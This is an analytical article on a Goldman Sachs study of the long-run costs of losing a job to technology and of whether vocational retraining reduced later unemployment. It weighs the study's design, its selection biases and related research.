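# Retraining and unemployment risk after technology-driven job loss: the Goldman Sachs study of April 2026

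## The Goldman Sachs study and the cost of losing a job to technology

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels reported that US workers who retrained after losing a job to technology were about 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again than those who did not retrain. Their wages also grew about 2 percentage points more over the next ten years.

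Both results come from a research note of 6 April 2026 on the long-run cost of losing a job to a new technology. Goldman had already estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers, about 11 million people, according to Wallace's report for CNN, *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*. (Goldman Sachs has since put the share at about 9%.) Mei and Rindels wanted to know what happens to people after they lose their jobs to technology. AI layoffs are too recent to have a ten-year record, so they looked at technologies that had been eliminating jobs since 1980. The figures here come from press accounts that quote the note at length. The fullest is Lichtenberg's (2026) article for Fortune, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*.

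A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer cut the job or closed, not someone who quit or was fired for misconduct. Scarring is lasting damage to pay, job security or wealth after such a loss. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If a group's risk of unemployment falls from 40% to 30%, it has fallen by 10 percentage points, which is a quarter of the original risk. A 10-point fall from 20% would halve the risk, so a result in percentage points is hard to judge without the starting figure.

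### How the study sorted workers

The data come from the National Longitudinal Surveys, a US federal programme that interviews the same people repeatedly over much of their lives. Unlike a one-off survey of who is out of work in a given month, these interviews let researchers studying scarring see what a person earned before a layoff, how long the search took, what kind of job came next and whether it lasted.

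Mei and Rindels used two cohorts totalling more than 20,000 people, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. The cohorts appear to come from the programme's two youth surveys, which began in 1979 with 12,686 people and in 1997 with 8,984.

They then identified, for each decade since 1980, the occupations in which technology had cut employment most steeply. The study counts anyone displaced from one of those occupations as a technology-displaced worker. CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, describes these workers as coming from shrinking, routine-heavy roles. A different Goldman note, from October 2026, gives an idea of the kind of work involved, though its list may not match the one from April. It covers 25 occupations, including typists, telephone operators, travel agents, proofreaders and bank tellers, according to 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*,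 a report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by about a quarter on average in the five years after the technology arrived, and digital photography eliminated nearly 60% of photo processors' jobs.

The study then compares technology-displaced workers with other displaced workers, who lost jobs in stable or growing occupations, and with never-displaced workers. The comparison with never-displaced workers gives the whole cost of being displaced from a shrinking occupation, while the comparison with other displaced workers gives the extra cost of coming from a shrinking occupation, beyond the cost that any layoff brings.

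This design classifies job losses by occupation rather than by the cause of each layoff. A typist whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to word processors still counts as technology-displaced, while an accountant replaced by software counts as "other" if the profession is growing. These errors mix the two groups and probably make the measured gap between them smaller than the true one.

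A second difficulty works in the opposite direction, because some of the apparent cost of losing a job may come from having worked in a declining occupation. Typists and nurses differ in typical pay, schooling and prospects before anyone loses a job, and a typist's pay would probably have grown more slowly over ten years even without a layoff. The best comparison for a displaced typist would be a typist who kept the job, but neither of Goldman's groups provides that. The press accounts do not report what adjustments, if any, Mei and Rindels made for such differences, how many of the 20,000 were displaced by technology, or how wide the margins of error are.

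The ten-year follow-up also excludes recent layoffs from the long-run results, since someone who lost a job in 2020 does not yet have ten years of later earnings to measure. Those results therefore cover the arrival of personal computers, factory automation and the internet, but not job losses caused by chatbots.

### What the job loss cost

| Outcome for technology-displaced workers | Against other displaced workers | Against never-displaced workers |
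|---|---|---|
| Time to find a new job | About one month longer | Does not apply |
| Real earnings in the new job | Down more than 3%, against a negligible loss | Does not apply |
| Growth in real earnings over ten years | 5 percentage points less | Nearly 10 percentage points less |

Real earnings are earnings adjusted for inflation. The accounts differ slightly on the pay cut. HR Grapevine (2026) quotes Mei as saying that technology-displaced workers lose more than 3% on re-employment, "compared with negligible losses" for people from more stable occupations. Lichtenberg reports that their loss is 3% larger than the other group's. The two versions agree if the other group loses almost nothing.

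The wording matters more for the ten-year result. Wallace writes that displaced workers' earnings were 10 percentage points below those of non-displaced workers after ten years, which sounds like a gap in the level of pay, but the sentence Lichtenberg quotes from the note is about growth. In an invented example, two people each earn $50,000 and one loses the job to technology. If the other's real pay rises by 25% over ten years, it reaches $62,500. If the displaced worker's pay grows by 10 percentage points less, or 15%, it reaches $57,500. The gap is then $5,000 a year, or 8% of the other worker's pay. If it opened at an even pace, the displaced worker would have lost about $25,000 over the decade, half a year of the old salary. That excludes the weeks without any pay. It may also exclude the initial 3% cut, if Mei and Rindels measured growth from the first pay in the new job rather than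 the last pay in the old one.

After ten years, technology-displaced workers are nearly 10 points behind people who never lost a job and 5 points behind people who lost some other kind of job, so the other displaced workers must be almost 5 points behind those who never lost a job. On these figures, about half of the long-term loss comes from being laid off and about half from the worker's old occupation. The loss from being laid off hardly shows at first, because other displaced workers take new jobs at nearly their old pay. They fall behind later, perhaps through missed promotions or a second layoff.

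That "negligible" is an average, so it could combine large losses for some workers with gains for others. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a separate survey of displaced workers, and *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports its latest results. They cover people who lost full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in them, and who have since found full-time work. About 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey, and the rest were earning less. A worker deciding how worried to be would also want to know how much outcomes vary.

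Job loss affects more than pay. Sor (2026), in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'*, reports for Business Insider that workers' risk of becoming unemployed again stayed elevated throughout the ten years after the first spell. None of the accounts gives a figure for the increase, although the main benefit that Goldman attributes to retraining is a reduction in this risk.

Workers displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. At any given age, they were less likely to be married than people who had never been displaced. The comparison with never-displaced workers is weakest here, although job loss could plausibly cause both differences. People with insecure jobs in their twenties often had less money and less family help to begin with, and would have bought homes later anyway.

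### Occupational downgrading

A layoff from a shrinking occupation does more lasting damage than a layoff from a healthy one. Mei and Rindels attribute much of the difference to occupational downgrading, in which laid-off workers move into more routine jobs that use fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. In a passage that Sor quotes, they say this happens because the technology that eliminated the workers' jobs also "eroded the value of their existing skills".

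A nurse who loses her job when a hospital closes has skills that are worth as much at another hospital. A typesetter laid off because a newspaper has bought desktop publishing software can apply to other newspapers, but they are buying the same software. The typesetter can still offer whatever carries over to other work, such as reliability or a driving licence, but employers pay less for that than for a trade. This would explain both the lower pay and the longer search, since it takes some weeks of looking to discover that the old kind of job has gone.

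Downgrading may also explain the repeated unemployment. Firms have found routine jobs the easiest to automate, so a worker who moves into more routine work after one wave of technology is more exposed to the next. Mei and Rindels write that retraining lowers workers' exposure to later automation because retrained workers tend to move up into jobs with more "abstract content", meaning jobs that require advanced skills and complement computers.

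Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska found a similar pattern with different data in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023). They used nearly all the job advertisements posted online in the United States to measure how much the skills employers asked for in each occupation had changed, then looked at what happened to people who lost jobs in those occupations. When new advertisements asked for skills the displaced workers lacked, the workers moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use their old skills. Braxton and Taska attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

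Braxton and Taska's 45% applies to the average displaced worker in any occupation, while the rough half that Goldman's figures imply applies only to workers from the occupations that technology hit hardest, so the two shares are not directly comparable. The two studies do agree on the mechanism. Braxton and Taska observed it more directly, because they could see in job advertisements which skills employers had started to ask for.

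Taska is also one of the four economists who wrote *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution. They argue that technology shocks damage long-term career prospects as well as current jobs and wages, and they report that workers' chances of moving into a better-paid occupation have fallen sharply. If so, a worker who drops to a lower-paid occupation today will find it harder to recover than one who did so in the earlier decades of the Goldman study.

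### Who lost less

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings over the ten years as other technology-displaced workers. They changed occupation more readily, mostly avoided occupational downgrading, and more often moved up into analytical jobs that new technology complements.

It is unclear from the accounts what the favoured workers' loss was half of. If, for illustration, they lost half as much as the other workers, made up half of the technology-displaced group, and the average loss was 10 points, then they lost about 7 points and the rest about 13. On this reading, an older worker without a degree in a small town should expect a larger loss than the headline figure.

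Workers who had spent less time in the job they lost also did better. In an October 2026 note quoted by Lichtenberg, Mei attributes this to their skills being "less occupation-specific and therefore more transferable". This fits well with the argument about downgrading, since someone with two years in a trade has less to lose when it collapses than someone with twenty. Younger workers have nearly always spent less time in their jobs, so short tenure may partly explain their advantage.

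Comparing young and old displaced workers in these data also means, to some extent, comparing earlier decades with later ones, which is another reason to read the age result with care. The older of the two youth surveys covers people born from 1957 to 1964. The data therefore include no displacements of people over 32 in the 1980s, and none of people over 50 before 2007.

Still, the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey shows a wide gap between age groups in how many people get back to work at all. Among displaced workers with at least three years in the lost job, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 had work again by January 2026, against 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Some of the older group will have chosen to retire.

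Mei and Rindels wrote that the age result runs "contrary to current concerns" that AI will be hardest on new graduates. Goldman research with rather different findings was in the news the same day. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, the bank's economists estimated that AI had reduced US employment by 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, with the heaviest effects on entry-level workers and Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties.

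The two notes are compatible because they cover different events. One is about who is losing work or never getting it, and the other is about how people fare after losing it. The CHRO Association draws the same distinction. A graduate who cannot find a first job is not a displaced worker, so the scarring results do not include that graduate. Young people could recover from layoffs better than older workers and still be hurt most by AI, if AI's main effect is to stop firms from hiring them.

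### Recessions

Losing a job to technology was worse in a recession on every measure that the accounts report. The gap in time unemployed between technology-displaced and other displaced workers grew by about three weeks. The gap in the risk of returning to unemployment grew by about 5 percentage points, as did the gap in the risk of leaving the labour force. People who leave the labour force are neither working nor looking for work. Official statistics do not count them as unemployed, so a group's unemployment rate can be lower just because some of its members have stopped looking for work.

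All laid-off workers have a harder time in a recession, when there are fewer openings and more applicants for each. Because these figures are differences between two groups of displaced workers, they show that a recession does additional harm to people from shrinking occupations. Lichtenberg's explanation is that firms cut routine jobs disproportionately in downturns, when the pressure to save money is greatest. A clerk displaced in a bad year is therefore looking for work alongside many other displaced clerks, while the remaining employers of clerks are also cutting back. In a good year, the same clerk might have found one of the last jobs of that kind and kept it until retirement.

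Joseph Briggs, who leads Goldman's global economics team, came to a similar view of timing in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the recession figures will be more relevant for planning help for displaced workers, because the average over all years would understate how long those workers will be out of a job and how many will stop looking.

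### How large the losses are beside academic estimates

Goldman's figures are small compared with the best-known estimate of the cost of job loss, which comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993). They used Pennsylvania administrative records of workers' quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. They identified people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and left while it was shedding a large part of its workforce, and compared their earnings with those of similarly long-serving workers who stayed in their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip before they left, then dropped steeply and never fully recovered. Their long-term losses averaged 25% a year.

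In the invented example above, a loss of 25% a year would add up to two and a half years of salary over a decade, compared with half a year in Goldman's study. Much of the difference probably comes from who was in each sample. Everyone in the Pennsylvania study had long tenure, and many lost jobs in heavy industry during the deep recession of the early 1980s, when the state's steel towns had few other employers. Goldman's cohorts include people laid off at 26 from a job they had held for a year. Goldman also found that losses were smaller for young workers and those with short tenure, and larger in recessions, so the two studies' findings are more alike than their estimates.

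Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that losses depended only slightly on a worker's age, whereas Mei and Rindels found them about half as large among the young. Tenure may explain the difference. In Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's Pennsylvania study, the younger workers had also spent at least six years with one employer, so young and old had comparable tenure. If tenure is the reason, a 33-year-old with ten years in a shrinking occupation can't count on the smaller losses Goldman found for the young.

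In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Per-Anders Edin, Tiernan Evans, Georg Graetz and colleagues (2023) followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and compared people whose occupations later shrank with similar people whose occupations did not. Swedish records include measures of cognitive and non-cognitive skills, so the researchers could account for differences between the people who enter different occupations. They found that occupational decline cost the average worker no more than 2% to 5% of total earnings over the 28 years.

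The Swedish average is low partly because it covers everyone who started in a declining occupation, including those who kept their jobs or left for better ones in time. Goldman's technology-displaced workers are by definition those who did not leave in time. Sweden also has stronger unions and more generous support for the unemployed than the United States, which may have reduced the losses. Still, the result is a useful check on how much harm a shrinking occupation does by itself. Most people in one suffered modest harm over their careers, and a minority had large losses.

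Workers who had been at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale at the start lost 8% to 11% of their career earnings, at least twice the average. Some of the Swedish losses came from lower pay and some from fewer years in work. People from the declining occupations also spent more time unemployed and in retraining than their counterparts.

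## How much lower unemployment was among workers who retrained

In the Goldman study, workers who retrained after losing a job to technology had a 10-percentage-point lower probability of returning to unemployment, and their cumulative wage growth over the following decade was about 2 points higher. According to Lichtenberg, workers counted as retrained if they took part in a vocational or technical programme within three years of losing their job.

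### Who counted as retrained

Vocational and technical programmes prepare people for a particular kind of job, such as electrician, dental assistant or network technician. The press accounts do not report whether a worker had to finish the programme, how long it had to last, or whether training by a new employer counted. If a two-week software course and a two-year diploma both count, the results combine very different amounts of training, and the effect of each course could be far from the average.

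Under the three-year rule, a clerk who lost her job in January 2000 counts as retrained if she enrolled by the end of 2002, whether she was still out of work or had found a new job and was taking evening classes. A clerk who waited until 2004 presumably belongs to the group that did not retrain. A clerk who took a university degree instead would also belong to that group if Mei and Rindels kept degrees separate from vocational programmes. Both learned new skills, so including them in the comparison group probably makes the measured benefit of training a little too small.

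It is also unclear when the ten years start. They probably start at the job loss, as in the rest of the study, since a worker who never trained has no graduation date to count from. In that case, a late starter could spend three of the ten years waiting to enrol, which would leave the training only seven years to have an effect.

### Two descriptions of the unemployment result

Sor and Lichtenberg describe the unemployment result differently. According to Sor, retrained workers had a lower probability of "being unemployed over that period", meaning the ten years. Lichtenberg's phrase, "returning to unemployment", suggests a measure of whether a worker became unemployed again at least once. Sor's phrase could mean the same thing, or it could refer to the share of the ten years that workers spent unemployed.

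These measures can produce very different results. A worker who is unemployed for two months of the decade and one who is unemployed for three years both count as a "yes" on the first measure, though the former spends less than 2% of the decade unemployed and the latter spends 30%.

A 10-point fall is believable on the yes-or-no measure but hard to believe for the share of ten years spent unemployed, because it would equal a full year, longer than most Americans are unemployed in a decade. eNewsPF's *Persons born in the latter years of the baby boom*, a reprint of an older government release, covers people born from 1957 to 1964, the same years as the older of the two youth surveys. Between the ages of 18 and 48, the men had jobs in 84% of weeks and were out of the labour force in 11%, so they were unemployed in about 5%. The women had jobs in 71% and were out of the labour force in 25%,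 so they were unemployed in about 4%.

At a 5% unemployment rate, a person is unemployed for about six months in a decade. Technology-displaced workers will have been unemployed for longer than that. For retraining to reduce unemployment by a year over a decade, workers who did not retrain would have to be unemployed for about 15% of that time, compared with only 5% for those who did. A gap that wide would be surprising, because technology-displaced workers took only about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job.

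The other accounts also fit the yes-or-no reading. The CHRO Association writes of "becoming unemployed again", and Lichtenberg, returning to the study in October, of "another spell of unemployment". All these writers were summarizing the same note, so their agreement is evidence of how Mei and Rindels worded the result. The result most likely means that about ten fewer in every hundred workers who retrained became unemployed again at any time in the ten years, compared with those who did not retrain.

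A third possibility is that Mei and Rindels measured the chance of being unemployed at some point in a typical year. Researchers who follow people after a layoff often estimate its effect separately for each later year, and Sor reports that the risk of another spell stayed high for ten years, which sounds like a year-by-year finding. A 10-point fall in yearly risk would be much larger than a 10-point fall over a decade. The press accounts do not make clear which measure the study used, and the calculations below use the ten-year reading.

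(Goldman's October note contains a different 10-point figure, for how much likelier people laid off from AI-exposed jobs were to be still unemployed a year later. It has nothing to do with retraining.)

Even on the ten-year reading, less unemployment does not necessarily mean more time in work, because some people may have left the labour force. Mei and Rindels write of "more stable employment", which suggests that the retrained workers stayed in jobs, but the accounts give no figure for how much of the decade either group spent in work.

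Time spent in class could also account for a little of the difference. Suppose that anyone with a job has a 5% chance each year of becoming unemployed. Someone who works for ten years would then have a 40% chance of becoming unemployed at least once. Someone who studies full time for the first year and works for the other nine would have a 37% chance, even if the course was useless, because they have no job to lose while studying. The real effect would be smaller than 3 points, since workers who do not retrain also spend part of the first year looking for a job.

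### The missing baseline

None of the accounts reports how many of the workers who did *not* retrain became unemployed again. The table works through three possible figures.

| Unemployed again within ten years, without retraining | With retraining | Reduction in risk | Equivalent risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | A sixth | 8.8% falls to 6.7% |
| 40% | 30% | A quarter | 5.0% falls to 3.5% |
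| 20% | 10% | Half | 2.2% falls to 1.0% |

These figures are illustrations, and the last column assumes that the risk is the same every year. If retraining caused the whole difference, then in every row one retrained worker in ten avoids another spell of unemployment because of the training. In the middle row, that means 30 of every 100 retrained workers become unemployed again despite the training, 60 would have stayed in work without it, and the remaining 10 stay in work because of it.

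For a government paying for the courses, one in ten may be the more useful number. If a place costs $5,000, keeping one person from returning to unemployment costs $50,000, whichever row is right. The baseline matters more to a worker thinking about enrolling. Someone with a 20% risk will probably be fine either way, while someone with a 60% risk would still have a 50% chance of another spell of unemployment after retraining.

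The true baseline is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom, because American jobs tend not to last long. People born from 1957 to 1964 held an average of 12.9 jobs between the ages of 18 and 58, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number of Jobs, Labor Market Experience, Marital Status, and Health* (2025). They held many of those jobs when they were young, but turnover stays high in middle age. In the release eNewsPF reprinted, 32% of jobs people started between 40 and 48 ended within a year, and 69% ended within five years.

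A displaced worker's next job will probably end within ten years. Many people avoid unemployment by going straight to another job or retiring. But workers displaced by technology have a higher risk of unemployment than other people, and a single spell at any point in the ten years counts. A baseline risk of 40% to 60% seems reasonable, which would mean that retrained workers' risk was between a sixth and a quarter lower.

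Mei and Rindels could calculate the baseline for displaced workers from the data they already have, because the surveys record people's spells of unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NLSY79 Round 29 News Release Supplemental Tables* include the number of spells that members of the older cohort had between ages 18 and 56, by age, sex and race, but they cover everyone in the cohort and don't show displaced workers separately.

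### What 2 points of wage growth is worth

The pay result is easier to express in dollars. If two technology-displaced workers each find a new job at $60,000, and the pay of the one who retrains grows by 2 percentage points more over the decade, that worker will earn $1,200 more in year ten. If the gap widens evenly, from $120 in the first year to $1,200 in the tenth, the retrained worker will earn $6,600 more in total over the decade. If the whole gap opened at the start, the total would be $12,000.

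Ten years of slightly faster wage growth adds up to $6,600, a little under six weeks' pay on a $60,000 salary. A worker who turns down a job at that salary to study full time for six months gives up $30,000. At $1,200 a year after the first ten years, recovering the rest would take nearly twenty more. Retraining looks much better financially for someone who studies in the evenings or who could not have found work during those months anyway.

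Retraining also offsets only part of the damage from job loss. The 2 points are about a fifth of the nearly 10-point gap in ten-year earnings growth between technology-displaced and never-displaced workers, and two fifths of the 5-point gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers.

These fractions are rough because the gaps are in earnings and the retraining result is in wages. A wage is a rate of pay, usually per hour, while earnings also depend on how many hours and weeks a person works. Someone on $30 an hour who is unemployed for half the year loses half of that year's earnings, but the wage is still $30 an hour. If Mei and Rindels used the words strictly, the 2 points leave out whatever the retrained workers gained by working more weeks, and retraining closed more of the earnings gap than these fractions suggest.

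In a passage that Sor quotes, Mei and Rindels write that retraining "could help to mitigate some of the negative effects" of displacement by AI and could enable workers to "earn modestly higher wages". "Modestly" seems right for a gain of $1,200 a year after ten years.

### The move into more abstract work

Mei and Rindels attribute the lower unemployment among retrained workers to their move into jobs with more abstract content. In a passage that Wallace quotes, they describe this as a move "up the occupational ladder".

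Economists who study automation often divide a job's tasks into routine, manual and abstract ones. Routine tasks, such as filing or posting figures to a ledger, follow fixed steps. Manual tasks, such as cleaning a hotel room, require moving about and handling things. Abstract tasks require judgement, problem-solving or persuasion. In the decades the Goldman study covers, computers replaced people in many routine tasks, because a programmer could write down the steps, but they mostly made people better at abstract tasks. Economists call a job complementary to technology when technology makes the person doing it more valuable. For example, an accountant with a spreadsheet can compare ten budgets in the time one used to take, so cheaper computers make the accountant more valuable.

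Suppose a bookkeeping clerk loses her job because her employer has bought accounting software. Without retraining, she takes the closest work she can find, which is data entry. Five years later her new employer automates data entry, and she is unemployed again. If she had taken a course in network support instead, she would have moved into work that grows as firms buy more computers. Her pay might be only a little higher than in data entry, but she would be less likely to lose her job to the next round of software.

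That is a sensible explanation of how retraining could reduce unemployment and why the benefit lasts. But the press accounts do not report how many retrained workers moved up, or how much of the 10-point difference these moves explain. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing retrained and other workers who ended up in the same kinds of occupation. If moving up protects people, the difference in unemployment should mostly disappear. Otherwise, something else is responsible, such as a college's contacts with local employers or the sort of person who enrols.

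Vocational programmes are also a slightly odd route into abstract work, since many teach manual trades such as welding, truck driving or hairdressing. Those trades could well have been safer than clerical work, because computers were bad at them too. If so, some of the retrained workers would have been safer for a different reason from the one Mei and Rindels give.

A much larger set of records gives the explanation little support. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, examines more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. They come from programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US federal law on training and job-search help. The researchers looked at how far people's wages recovered after a programme and whether their new jobs involved fewer routine tasks than their old ones.

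Researchers found that the programmes rarely moved people into work that was less exposed to automation. Many participants went back to their previous field. Good outcomes were mostly due to higher wages, which the programmes may not have caused. People tend to seek help when their pay is unusually low, so it would often have recovered anyway.

The federal programmes serve all kinds of jobseekers, though, and many participants get job-search advice but no training. A laid-off warehouse worker can often go back to warehouse work. The workers in the Goldman study came from shrinking occupations, so they had more reason to switch, and those who retrained may have moved up even though most people in federal programmes do not. The DeepMind paper is therefore better evidence about ordinary public programmes than about the retrained workers in the Goldman study.

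Another difficulty is that people often move up without retraining. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) uses LinkedIn résumé data and finds that young workers move into higher-paying and less routine occupations within the first decade of their careers. In Gaur's model, much of this movement comes from what they learn on the job. If the people who retrained were younger than those who did not, some of their progress may have been normal for people in their twenties.

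### Why job security would improve more than pay

The 10-point change in the chance of unemployment and the 2-point change in pay growth are not comparable until both are in dollars. They therefore don't show that retraining does five times as much for job security as for pay.

If another spell of unemployment lasted 20 weeks, a worker earning $60,000 a year would lose about $23,000 in pay. Lowering the chance of that loss by 10 percentage points is worth $2,300 on average, less than the $6,600 from faster wage growth. This estimate leaves out unemployment benefits, which would reduce the $2,300, and any lasting damage to pay from a second layoff, which would increase it. It also treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than a small certain loss, whereas most people with a mortgage would consider the risk worse.

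The effect on pay is still surprisingly small if retrained workers were moving into more skilled jobs. One likely reason is that they entered those jobs as beginners. A clerk with 20 years' experience who becomes a junior technician loses the extra pay that experience brought, while one who stays in clerical work keeps some of it. The better occupation has to make up for that loss before retraining raises the worker's pay. But working in an occupation that the firm still needs could make even a beginner less likely to be laid off.

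Autor and Thompson (2026) suggest another possible reason in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They argue that automation's effect on an occupation's pay depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work takes more expertise, fewer people can do it, and wages rise. If it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do the job, and the newcomers tend to bring wages down. Wages and employment can therefore move in opposite directions.

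Short vocational courses can only prepare people for occupations that take little training to enter. Technology may have made some of these occupations easier to enter, so that there is plenty of work but a steady supply of new applicants keeps pay from rising much. That would roughly explain Goldman's finding that retrained workers had better job security but only slightly better pay. This explanation is speculative, since the accounts do not report which occupations the retrained workers entered. It also fits poorly with Mei and Rindels' explanation, in which workers move into jobs that require more advanced skills.

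The study could also understate the pay benefit of retraining, because a survey can record a current wage only for someone who has a job. If the workers who did worst without retraining were unemployed at the end of the ten years, and Mei and Rindels left them out of the wage comparison, then the comparison included only the more successful of the workers who had not retrained.

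## Whether retraining caused the difference

Workers in the Goldman study enrolled in courses because they wanted to and had the time, or because an employer sent them, not because researchers assigned them. Those who enrolled may already have had better job prospects, in which case they would have been unemployed less often even without the course. Economists call this problem selection, and it can produce a large difference between two groups even when the training has no effect.

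### A 10-point gap with no effect

Suppose technology displaces 200 workers. Half of them have a 30% risk of becoming unemployed again within ten years, perhaps because they are healthier or live near more employers. The other half have a 50% risk. One hundred workers take a course that teaches them nothing, and 75 of those 100 come from the low-risk half.

| | Low-risk workers | High-risk workers | Number unemployed again | Risk |
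|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 75 | 25 | 22.5 + 12.5 = 35 | 35% |
| Untrained | 25 | 75 | 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 | 45% |

The trained workers do 10 points better, as they did in the Goldman study, although the course changed nobody's risk.

The size of this false effect depends on how unevenly people enrol. If 60 of the 100 trainees were low-risk, the gap would be 4 points. A 10-point gap would require a three-to-one split between workers whose risks differ by 20 points, which is fairly strong sorting but not implausible. Selection could also account for only part of the gap. A 4-point difference from selection plus a 6-point benefit from training would look the same in the data as a 10-point benefit from training alone.

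### Which way selection runs

Comparing workers who train with those who don't can overstate the benefit of training, because the keenest and most capable workers may be more likely to train. Some evidence supports this. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evaluations of economic policy, describes a Swedish study of vocational training in which more able people were more likely to take part.

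But people with good prospects also have less reason to train. In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, a study of Danish job seekers, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025) point out that someone with a job offer pending may not sign up for a long course. Researchers rarely know about the offer. When they compared trained and untrained people using a rich set of statistical controls, classroom training appeared to reduce employment. A natural experiment on the same people, based on near-random differences in who was sent to training, suggested that training increased employment substantially. The trainees' disadvantage appeared while they were still waiting for their courses to start, before the teaching could have affected them.

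The direction of selection into training may differ between Denmark and the United States. Danish caseworkers assign people to courses, and job seekers who refuse can lose their benefits. American workers mostly have to find a course themselves and often pay for it, which favours people with savings, spare time and confidence in the classroom. Selection therefore probably makes training look more effective in the Goldman study than it was, but given the Danish result, this is not certain.

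Selection may work differently for pay. *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of methods in labour economics, describes "Ashenfelter's dip", the tendency of people to enter training after a temporary fall in earnings, so that some of their later gain is a return to normal. A displaced clerk who takes a stopgap job at two thirds of her old pay has a good reason to enrol, and her pay has more room to recover than that of a clerk who went straight into a job similar to her old one. If Mei and Rindels measured wage growth from the first job after displacement, this recovery could account for some or all of the extra 2 points.

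### Biases from timing

A lot can happen in the three years that workers had to enrol, and what happens early on can determine who trains.

Some workers find a secure job within weeks and never need a course. They improve the untrained group's record, which makes training look less useful than it is. Van den Berg and Vikström (2019), in *Long-Run Effects of Dynamically Assigned Treatments*, measured this bias in a US federal programme that offered job seekers both counselling and training. The standard method understated the effect of training on later earnings by about 20%, because the untrained group included too many people who left the programme quickly and probably had better prospects. A correction of that size would raise Goldman's 10 points to 12 or 13, though the bias may not be as large for unemployment as for earnings.

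A related problem arises when researchers count people as trained only if they enrol before leaving unemployment. As *IPW estimation and related estimators for evaluation of active labor market policies* (2014) explains, people who stay unemployed longer have more chances to enrol, so who counts as trained depends partly on the outcome. Goldman's fixed three-year window largely avoids this problem, because workers who enrol after finding a job still count as trained.

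The window also makes training look worse than it is, because it can count unemployment that came before the course. A worker might lose a job in January 2000, find another, lose that one in 2001 and enrol in 2002. That worker counts as both retrained and unemployed again, although the second spell came before the course and may have been the reason for it. At a risk of 5% a year, about 10 in every 100 workers would have another spell within two years, and a course taken afterwards could not have prevented it.

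Time in class, by contrast, lowers the measured risk of unemployment, because full-time students usually don't count as unemployed. In the earlier example, a year of study lowered it by about 3 points at most. Study can also hide a second layoff. If a worker loses a new job on Friday and starts a course on Monday, the survey may show no unemployment.

The measured effect of retraining also depends on when researchers start counting. *Swedish Labour Market Training and the Duration of Unemployment* found that people moved into work much faster shortly after finishing a course. But when the researchers included the time spent on the course, the effect on the average length of unemployment was often close to zero because of lock-in, the delay in returning to work while a person is in training.

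Mei and Rindels could remove several of these biases by measuring everyone's unemployment from the end of the third year, over the remaining seven. Most of the courses would be over by that point, and unemployment before then would no longer count against the people who trained. They would still need to compare workers who were in similar positions at that date, since someone three years into a steady job has a lower risk of unemployment than someone still looking for work.

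### How the surveys record training

National Longitudinal Surveys' *Training*, the official guide to the training data in the older youth survey, lists the details interviewers record about each programme, including the type of provider, the month and year the programme began and ended, the hours per week and whether the person completed it. Mei and Rindels could therefore have distinguished a two-week course from a two-year one, and people who finished from those who dropped out.

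The guide also helps show whether training by an employer counts as retraining, which is unclear from the press accounts. Lichtenberg's phrase is "vocational or technical programs". The older survey uses almost the same phrase as a general label for training outside ordinary schooling, including company training, apprenticeships and some on-the-job training as well as courses at vocational institutes. If Mei and Rindels used this general category, some of their retrained workers had been trained by their new employers.

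If the training came from new employers, that would be a serious problem for the causal claim. Displaced workers would have had to find a job before they could receive it, and employers have more reason to train people they expect to keep. The training would then be partly a sign of a stable job, and retrained workers would have less unemployment even if they learned nothing. Training by employers would also help to explain how "vocational" training led to more abstract work, since company courses include software and management classes for office staff.

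Researchers can check this because, from 1982 to 1984 and again from 1988, interviewers asked who paid for the training. In the version in National Longitudinal Surveys' *Questionnaire Public Report* (2024), they ask whether an employer paid for or provided the programme, and they record "yes" even if the employer paid only part of the cost. If the 10-point gap remained after Mei and Rindels left out employer-funded training, it would be much better evidence that displaced workers benefit from retraining.

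The definition of training also changed. Until 1986, interviewers asked only about programmes that lasted more than a month. They dropped that limit in 1988, so a three-week word-processing course would count as training in 1990 but not in 1985. After 1986 they also stopped asking which occupation the training was for, so for most of the period researchers have to infer what people trained for from the jobs they did next.

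In the younger survey, whether a course counts as training can depend on why the person took it. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Questionnaire Public Report* (2023) includes a question for people who attended college for a vocational certificate or for classes outside a degree. Interviewers ask whether they took the courses to find a job more easily, improve their job skills or learn a new job. Only those who answer yes go on to report the courses as training, so two people in the same evening class could end up in different groups.

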